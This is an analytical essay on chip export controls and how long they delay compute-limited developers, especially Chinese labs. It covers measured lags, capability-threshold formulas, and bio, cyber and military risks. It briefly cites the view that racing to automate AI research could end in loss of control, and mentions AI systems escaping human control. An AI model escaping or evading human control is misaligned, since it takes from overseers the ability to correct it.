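The size of the advantage depends on how far AI labour can replace experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Because training compute also contributes to progress, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute count equally in research, the contribution of labour has to rise by the square of that, or about four- to ninefold allowing for uncertainty. Cotra, who works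 at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses that the present figure is about tenfold, because ideas also get harder to find at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. Counting that extra compute cuts AI's share of the speed-up from METR's 80% to less than half. The argument uses a formula in which

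software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Increasing labour tenfold speeds up progress 3.5-fold if the number of chips stays the same, and tenfold if research compute also increases tenfold. A cut-off developer can't add chips, so even with a copy of the leader's best model it would be limited to the smaller gain. It would also have to split its existing chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

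If the acceleration compounds, months of lag become almost useless as a measure of the gap in ability. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, so a six-month lag would mean an enormous gap. It is uncertain whether progress can compound this way without more chips. In an earlier paper, Tadepalli simulated AI research with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of runs. The main uncertainty was how fast AI becomes more efficient. Acceleration occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

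A cut-off developer has fixed compute. In Tadepalli's model, the condition for acceleration does not depend on the number of chips, so this developer could eventually accelerate too, though it would start from a slower pace because it can run fewer AI researchers. Under that model, the controls would delay acceleration but not rule it out. However, the model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes instead that experimental compute is the bottleneck, in which case a frozen stock of chips could not produce such an acceleration.

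## What has happened to restricted developers so far

Chinese companies have built AI models under US chip controls since October 2022. By most measurements since then, their best models have been four to eight months behind the American frontier, and the lag has shrunk since 2024. The lag formula predicts a growing lag for a developer with no new chips, but Chinese companies were never fully cut off. The first reports of what happens when they lose more of their access did not appear until November 2026.

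### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI has measured how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones on its Capabilities Index for every day since 2023. The lag is the time since the leading American model last scored no more than one point above the best Chinese model released by that day. It averages seven months and has ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, then drops in one step. In late December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag had reached eight months.

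The US government's testing body, CAISI, runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It used a method from exam statistics, in which the probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4's ability came out close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

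Later models came closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking alone, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports a similar trend in hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The best open-weight models, which were Chinese, trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on tests in which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

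Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, was the strongest of these models. scaling01's estimate of a lag of about five months rises to six when measured between trend lines fitted to each country's releases, because Kimi K3 scored above the Chinese trend line. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) did not estimate a lag in months for Kimi K3's hacking ability. In its tests on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

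### How a 3% gap can equal a lag of several months

By other measurements, the gap looks almost negligible. Stanford University's AI Index team concluded in *Technical Performance* (2026) that it had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers and the votes are converted into chess-style ratings. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points.

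In the standard chess formula, a model with a lead of d points wins a vote with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is about how often people preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller version, GPT-5-mini. The 2.7% gap is harder to interpret, because the zero point of a chess rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted votes the same but cut the gap to 1.6%.

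The same ratings also imply a lag in months. The top American rating rose from just over 1,300 points in May 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about six points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gain takes six or seven months, so Stanford's 2.7% gap is consistent with Epoch AI's seven-month average. This conversion is rough because the pace varied and Arena's ratings shift as new models join.

On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in late 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. The difference is only 6%, but the frontier gains 14 points a year, so the gap equals more than seven months of progress.

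Tests also hide differences between models when the best ones score close to the maximum. The table compares some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 with those for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in that evaluation.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
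| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The gap is 3 to 6 points in the first two rows and 33 to 39 in the last three. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time.

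The newest percentages come from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It put the average gap between Chinese and US models at 10–15% over the year before June 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had fallen to about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The direction is probably right, since CAISI and the British institute also found a shorter lag in the summer. But converting a percentage gap into a time lag requires an estimate of how fast the frontier's score is rising.

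### What makes the lag look shorter than it is

Developers choose which results to publish and can train on tests whose questions are public, so their own reports can understate how far behind they are. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's report put V4 level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found a lag of eight months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and developers could not download the questions for two of them. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

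Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 24 covered vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 points out that none covered hacking, biology or advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A company that wants web pages designed may be as well served by Kimi K3 as by any American model, but the published results are a poor guide to abilities Moonshot did not test.

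Unreleased models, such as Mythos Preview in the weeks before its announcement, also make the measured lag look shorter than it is. scaling01 suspects that American companies held back their strongest models in mid-2026 because they were unsure how the law would treat models with dangerous hacking or weapons abilities. Chinese companies also do less safety testing before a release, which could hide about another month of lag.

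If scaling01 is right, the gap narrowed in the summer partly because of a pause in American releases. The autumn results fit that explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, about 18 points above scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3. The frontier had passed Kimi K3's score by early March. Unless a newer Chinese model has scored higher than Kimi K3, the lag by Epoch AI's method was about eight months when Fable 5.2 came out, and it has grown since.

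### Why the record is no test of a full cut-off

Chinese developers kept getting American chips throughout. Rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive in the development of their best model, Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). Chinese developers also kept distilling American models when individual companies blocked them. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

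The record also has no period without controls for comparison. Epoch AI's series starts in January 2023, three months after the first chip rules, and Chinese companies could still use the chips they had already bought. Nobody can tell from these figures how short the lag would have been if China had been free to buy chips.

The measured lag allows a rough check of the lag formula, whose cases add about four to 12 months of lag a year. At those rates, a developer cut off in January 2023 would have fallen another 15 to 43 months behind by July 2026. The measured lag instead fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about five when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

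The formula works better with China's actual chip supply. By official figures, its AI computing capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026. Suppose that rate held from May 2024 and that methods improved threefold a year on both sides. If the frontier's training compute grew fivefold a year, China's lag should have grown by about three months a year, or six months in total. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as chip sales, the lag should have stayed the same. The slower rate is plausible because no known training run has been larger than Grok 4's.

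Even then, the formula doesn't account for a nine-month fall. Distillation could explain four to seven months of it, if Epoch AI's estimate of the compute that distillation saves is right. Chinese developers' late start probably explains much of the rest. In early 2024 they were still working to match GPT-4, whose general recipe other companies had already repeated. Neither is likely to bring the same gain again, because the benefit of distillation doesn't build up and a late starter eventually runs out of old results to repeat.

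### Moonshot and Z.AI in November 2026

The closest thing to a test of a tighter cut-off began in November 2026, when American companies were blocking more distillation and the Commerce Department introduced its rule on rented compute. Z.AI's flagship model, GLM-5.5, has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind its current products, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. Safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, and Z.AI hoped to finish training it by the end of the year. One person familiar with the work said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

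Cornelißen notes that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, would arrive in mid-2027 if losing all its overseas compute doubles the company's six-month interval between major releases.

These accounts are thin. The English and German articles rely on the same few anonymously sourced reports by Reuters and The Information, so they do not confirm one another. The rule had been in force for only a week, with a grace period until February 2027, so it can't have caused the delay that had already happened. The sources are forecasting the rule's effect, whereas Z.AI has already experienced the effect of the safeguards.

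Moonshot's estimate can be compared with the formula. By scaling01's count, the company has gained 13.8 points a year on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly the frontier's long-run pace. If each new model brought the same improvement as before but took twice as long, Moonshot would make half a year of frontier progress each year. Its lag would then grow by six months a year, close to the 7.4 months in the formula's starting case.

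A longer interval between releases might do less damage if Moonshot used the time to make a bigger improvement. But even if Kimi K4 came as close to the frontier of its day as Kimi K3 did, the average lag would rise by three months, because the frontier would keep moving while customers waited up to a year for the next model instead of six months.

Z.AI has partly worked around the delay. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. A developer short of compute can keep improving an older model for some time, but the improvements have to come from better methods rather than greater size.

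### Forecasts for 2027

Some analysts expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that it could reach nine months. The lag formula gives a similar figure under Rhodium Group's strict scenario, in which the compute gap grows from sixfold to 12-fold in 2027. At the formula's starting rates, that doubling would add about three months, taking a lag of five or six months to eight or nine. Losing distillation as well could add another five to seven months, for a total of 13 to 16. That is within the 12 to 18 months that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave for the American lead without distillation.

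The reports from Moonshot and Z.AI have already weakened one forecast. In July, scaling01 extended each company's trend on Epoch AI's index and expected both to reach Mythos Preview's estimated score at the end of December 2026. Neither company's flagship is likely to appear by then. If Kimi K4 came out in July 2027 and only matched Mythos Preview, Moonshot's catch-up time would be 15 months instead of the projected eight and a half.

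Other forecasters expect the gap to keep narrowing. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence doubts that the United States can keep its lead for long. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since shrunk to two or three months. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, puts Chinese systems three to 12 months behind and catching up quickly. scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the coding-heavy Artificial Analysis index, but never cross on Epoch AI's broader index.

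The argument that the gap will keep narrowing relies mostly on trends from a period when Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips and distill the best American models. scaling01 finds that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025, and lists distillation among the likely reasons. If distillation is the main reason, the trend should weaken as safeguards against it improve. Chinese chips will not immediately replace the lost Nvidia supply. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that these chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models.

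A wider gap in 2027 therefore seems more likely than a narrower one, as long as the United States enforces the new rule. The change may not appear in published scores for months, because Chinese companies can still release models they trained before the deadline on rented chips, even as their capacity to train the next generation shrinks.

### Soviet computers under Western export controls

The Soviet Union is the best-known earlier case of a state that could not freely buy leading computers. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. IBM announced its System/360 family of computers in 1964. At the end of 1969 the Soviet Union and its East European allies agreed to build machines that could run the same software, and the first appeared in 1972. By then IBM had already announced the System/360's successor,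 so the copies were about eight years behind the original and a generation behind the frontier. Export controls were only one cause of the lag. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable components and disk drives, and planners took years to settle on a design. China has similar trouble with high-bandwidth memory, because a country can know how a part works and still lack the factories to make it. But Soviet engineers had to manufacture every machine they used to run copied software, while a Chinese developer that downloads a model's weights can run them the same day on chips it already owns.

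## Which capabilities controls keep out of reach, and for how long

A cut-off developer can fall further behind the frontier every year and still reach any fixed level of ability, because the compute that level requires keeps falling. Suppose its chips supply 1/M of the compute a dangerous capability needs today, and better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of K each year. The developer can train a model with the capability after

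t = ln M / ln K years.

A developer with a thousandth of the compute needed for a capability reaches it in 6.3 years if its efficiency improves threefold a year, in 3 years if it improves tenfold a year, and in 2.3 years if it improves twentyfold a year. A developer working alone probably gains two- to threefold a year, and the higher rates come from studies of the whole field.

| Shortfall in compute (M) | Years at K = 2 | Years at K = 3 | Years at K = 10 | Years at K = 20 |
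|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4 | 3.1 |

The lag grows in the meantime. Suppose the frontier has just reached the capability, its compute grows fivefold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year for everyone. A developer whose compute stays at a thousandth of the frontier's current level starts 2.6 years behind. It reaches the capability 6.3 years later, by which time its lag has grown to 6.3 years.

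The shortfall depends on how many chips a developer has. In 100 days, a company with 1,000 H100s can do a training run about 1/140 the size of Grok 4's, so at K = 3 it could match Grok 4 in four and a half years. A state with 100,000 H100s could match it in four months.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, that algorithms keep improving at a steady rate, and that the improvements reach the developer. The last assumption matters most. In the simple research model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a developer that discovers everything itself on a fixed stock of chips improves more slowly each year. Starting from a threefold yearly gain, it would need about five years to cut its compute needs tenfold, 25 years to cut them 100-fold and more than a century to cut them 1,000-fold. A complete halt in the spread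 of methods would change the answer far more than any plausible rate of chip failure. Losing 5% of the chips a year adds only about four months to the formula's 6.3 years.

Nobody knows M for a capability that no model has yet shown. A tenfold error in M moves the estimated date by about two years at K = 3 and by one year at K = 10. The developer can also reduce M by training for longer. At K = 3, training for a year instead of 100 days shortens the wait by about 14 months.

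Training is only one way to get a capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, its own yearly rate of success. If the routes are independent and their rates constant, the average wait for the first success is one divided by the sum of the rates. Suppose theft alone would take four years on average and an adequate open release would take two. The average wait for whichever comes first would then be 16 months, even if chip controls block the developer from training anything.

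### Capabilities with and without an upper limit

Chip controls can do more when a task rewards continued improvement than when a fixed level of ability is enough. Fogelson and colleagues expect export controls to sustain a lasting gap where further improvement always stays valuable, but only to delay a restricted developer where measured performance has an upper limit.

Chess is their example. A cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion, so a stronger chess program makes no difference to someone who wants to beat humans. It makes a great deal of difference to someone who wants to beat other programs. If A and B are the two players' strengths, A wins with probability

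A / (A + B).

Suppose a cut-off developer, the frontier and a human champion all start with a strength of 10. Later the developer has 100, the frontier 1,000 and the champion still 10. The developer now beats the champion 91% of the time but the frontier only 9% of the time.

Catching up can take a long time even on a measure that has a limit. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. If their models start equal, the gap in prediction error widens for a little over three years and then narrows. With an older estimate of how quickly errors fall as compute grows, the gap widens for about ten years. Using the lag formula's starting rates for a cut-off developer, the same equation gives a gap that peaks after a little over three and a half years and is still just over half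 its peak after ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues also find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. They are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn skills by practice instead of by imitating human text.

### Help with biological weapons

Once a model can give a novice correct and complete advice on making a known pathogen, a better model adds little. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models already outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It also puts open-weight models in general only four to eight months behind closed ones. A cut-off developer may therefore already be able to download models with much of this ability and run them on chips it owns.

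Someone with expert-level answers still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work to make a weapon, but these obstacles can be lower than they seem. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They fear that AI could give such a group the expertise it lacked. They also argue that biology favours the attacker, because pathogens copy themselves and cures take a long time to develop.

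Specialised design tools need even less compute. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat AlphaFold's training run in about three days. Almost any owner of AI chips already has enough compute to train a tool of that size, but lacks the data and skill.

### Attacks on software that defenders keep repairing

The level of hacking ability that makes a model too dangerous can change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets its danger level by weighing a model's abilities and likely users against how much harm a society can absorb, so the same model can be too dangerous for one country and tolerable for another.

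Stronger defences increase the compute an attacker needs. If they multiply it by D each year, the time to the threshold becomes

t = ln M / (ln K − ln D).

An attacker that needs 1,000 times its current capacity (M = 1,000) and triples that capacity every year (K = 3) gets there in 6.3 years if the requirement stays fixed. If defences double the requirement every year, the attacker needs 17 years, and if they triple it, the attacker never gets there. In the tripling case, controls can protect the software for as long as the defenders keep up that pace.

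Some defenders can't fix their software quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast Google's Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates, with power grids and water systems, where software can go unrepaired for years or decades. Some operators can't interrupt a service to install a fix, and some software makers have gone out of business. Against such targets, D is close to 1, so an old model remains about as dangerous as it was when new.

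Cheap models also allow more attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares what different models cost to run in a simulated attack on a company network. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with Claude, though repetition helps only if the weaker model can sometimes succeed. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so attacks on a guarded company would be harder.

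Fogelson and colleagues divide hacking skills in a similar way. Reliably reproducing a known software flaw is a fixed skill. How many targets an attacker can hit at once, how fast it works and how well it adapts to a defender have no obvious limit, and a developer with few chips stays behind on those.

### Military competition

Some of the AI already in use on battlefields needs very little compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These models run on small Nvidia computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Researchers have also identified a Chinese-made dataset for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

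Gupta and Reddie argue that an army can benefit from AI without matching American systems, as long as its model is good enough to let a cheap drone destroy a tank or an air-defence system that costs far more. Limits on frontier compute do almost nothing to prevent that.

Hendrycks and colleagues focus on other uses, where a rival's relative position matters. They expect national power to depend increasingly on how many capable AI agents a country can run, and they think advanced AI could speed up weapons research enough to give one state a decisive advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct competition even a slight edge can bring a disproportionate reward, as it does for the fastest trader in a financial market. Controls could therefore preserve an American advantage in intelligence analysis or weapons design while doing little to stop rivals from building drones that recognise tanks.

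### Automated research

The ability to automate AI research is also a threshold, but crossing it changes how fast the developer reaches the next one. Suppose a developer with a 1,000-fold shortfall improves its algorithms threefold a year for three years, then has a model that can raise the rate to tenfold a year. It would close the shortfall in 4.6 years instead of 6.3. This assumes the developer has enough chips to run the automated researchers and test their ideas, which is doubtful if its stock is small.

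The leader would normally be the first to automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think the first state to do this might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely, but that a race to do it would probably end in loss of control.

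Controls are most likely to have a lasting effect on a rival's relative position in this case, but they also provide the least assurance about what the rival can eventually do. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips may never catch up, but it may still automate enough research to build something dangerous.

### Using the delay to adapt

If controls only postpone a fixed capability, their value depends on what people do in the meantime, as Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She writes that chip export controls can limit how many developers build the largest computing clusters but are useless for stopping someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement. Such small setups matter because an ability such as helping a novice attack a power grid soon becomes cheap.

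Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs still need enriched uranium, and according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that physical bottleneck made nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable, though the controls still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

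The same erosion happens quickly with AI chips. If a capability needs 100,000 chips to train today, a single eight-chip server could train it after about nine years at K = 3, or about four years at K = 10.

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to improve security at water and power companies, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports limited controls that lengthen the buffer, such as delaying open releases, and better forecasts so that these preparations can start earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged such adaptation, partly because restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

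A buffer helps only if defenders finish in time. Commey models a period in which selected defenders have a model before its public release. It creates a head start only if they deploy their protection before the release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ and the period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

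In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries take a little over a year on average. If defenders take six months on average and the public release also comes after six months, defenders succeed 52% of the time. Delaying the release to a year raises that to 64%. Halving the defenders' average time to three months, with the release still at six months, raises it to 74%. Commey also warns that restrictions can delay poorly funded defenders more than a well-funded adversary, which has other ways of getting the model.

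Recent experience in software security suggests that deployment is the weak point. AISI warns that the recent lead of four to seven months over open models may not predict how quickly they will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Anthropic gave a small group of large technology organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, such models have since made it faster to find flaws but not to fix them.

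*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares the buffer to a Covid lockdown. China kept the virus out for about two years, but many vulnerable elderly people were still unvaccinated when the restrictions ended, and a wave of deaths followed. The paper argues that governments should pay for tools that hospitals, utilities and ports can use, and for engineers to install them. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to act. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

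Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail if several dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument also excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control, since societies have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

### The case for lasting denial

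Hendrycks and colleagues reject adaptation as the main answer to capabilities that favour attackers and could kill large numbers of people. Even one failure with these may be too many, and defenders may never catch up. Many viruses still have no cure, and decades of American work on missile defence did not make nuclear missiles obsolete.

Proposed nonproliferation controls would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each recipient, inspectors would check that the chips remained at their recorded locations, and the chips could stop working if they crossed a forbidden border. Owners would also have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete chips, which would close a gap because old chips can still train models. The 9,600 used A100s once offered on eBay have about as much computing power as 3,200 H100s. In 100 days they could complete a training run about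 1/45 the size of Grok 4's. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year (K = 3), that puts Grok 4's level of ability about three and a half years away.

These measures limit the number of chips but do not slow algorithmic progress, so the capability stays out of reach only while M outpaces K. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that compute still determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and benchmark scores. That correlation shows that larger runs produce better models, but not that the compute needed for a given score stays the same, and the evidence on algorithmic progress shows that it falls every year.

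Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, starts from that erosion in *The Closing Window*. The paper concludes that governments wanting to stop dangerous AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips, to lower K itself. It also explains why governments would have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe, help substantially to build a model that can, or do either after being modified.

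Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which only a limited number of sites have, but running it takes a few dozen or fewer. Once the model exists, governments would have to control inference too, by detecting forbidden work or ensuring that chips run only approved models. If the developer has kept the weights private, inspectors could begin with that developer. If the developer or a thief has released them, inspectors would have to find every small cluster that could run the model. China's chips alone could make up more than 100,000 clusters large enough to run Kimi K3.

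Deleting the model would not reassure a suspicious rival, because training leaves so many copies of the weights that no one could prove they were all gone. Tamper-proof logs would not be enough either, since someone could recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. Monitoring that started after the training run might also miss a copy that had already been moved off-site.

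This argument is strong for capabilities that no model has yet, but much weaker for those that downloadable models already have, including some of the biological and hacking skills that AISI has measured. For these, adaptation is the main option left. Prevention also requires someone to recognise a dangerous training run in advance, and Barnett concedes that nobody can say where the point of no return lies. Barnett therefore proposes building the means of control before anyone knows whether governments will need them.

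Lasting denial and adaptation are therefore less opposed than they seem. Toner says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two because they expect very fast progress. The remaining disagreement is over capabilities for which no defence would be ready in time. Chip controls alone don't settle it, because at any K above 1 they only delay access.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

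All of these calculations measure danger by the compute needed to train a model. Gupta and Reddie argue that this is a poor proxy for the risk that someone will use AI as a weapon. Rules based on compute can miss a small targeting model and still restrict a large model that nobody would use as a weapon. Such rules also favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and governments can easily bargain the limits away. As evidence, Gupta and Reddie cite Washington's reversals on chip exports. Officials justified these mainly by the burden on industry and diplomacy, with little discussion of which weapons the rules were meant to prevent.

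Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by a system's intended use and by what it can immediately do. A test would measure whether a model can, for example, find and exploit a software flaw or recognise a military target through jamming, and would record the data and hardware the model needed. If a group of mid-range chips proved to be enough, the Commerce Department would tighten its limits. Gupta and Reddie would still limit compute, but they want officials to base the limits on measured abilities instead of treating the limits as the definition of danger.

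The criticism is convincing for specialised systems such as drone software and biological design tools, whose training runs fall far below any practical compute limit, but less convincing for general models, whose broad abilities rise with compute. Tests also have a disadvantage that compute limits avoid, because an evaluator can test only a model that already exists. If Barnett is right that nobody can verify that a model has been deleted, a test that finds a catastrophic ability comes too late to prevent that model and can only help officials set the limit for the next one.

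## Whether controls based on computing power stay stable

A control on compute is stable if it stays effective without constant tightening and gives neither side a growing reason to break it or strike first. American chip controls have needed frequent revision. The US government extended the first rules in 2023 and has reversed course more than once since, most recently by restricting rented compute after offering China the H200. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these reversals leave allied countries in the chip supply chain unable to plan. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records that senators of both parties demanded tighter controls on 3 December. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways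 around the existing rules.

### A limit that has to keep falling

Export controls limit how many chips a rival can get. Some proposals would go further and forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

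A fixed limit allows more capable models every year, because better algorithms get more out of 10^24 FLOP. To keep permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower the limit as fast as algorithms improve. The table shows how far the limit would fall and how many H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, would be needed to reach it in 100 days.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Limit if compute needs fall threefold a year | H100s that reach it in 100 days | Limit if compute needs fall tenfold a year | H100s that reach it in 100 days |
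|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 290 | 10^24 | 290 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 | 96 | 10^23 | 29 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 | 32 | 10^22 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 | 11 | 10^21 | Less than one |
| 5 | 4.1×10^21 | 1 | 10^19 | Less than one |

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lowered limit after about two years and eight months at the threefold rate, or after 15 months at the tenfold rate. A developer willing to train for a year would reach it sooner in both cases. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

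The November rule on rented compute has the same problem. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, its threshold would have to fall from about 760 H100s to about 28 after three years to keep blocking the same models. A government that only wants to keep a rival behind has less reason to worry, because its own developers use the better algorithms too.

Governments could plan for steady erosion of these controls, but a sudden advance is harder to handle. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, nearly two years' worth of average progress. Longer reasoning can also make a model more capable without further training, so a limit on training would miss the gain.

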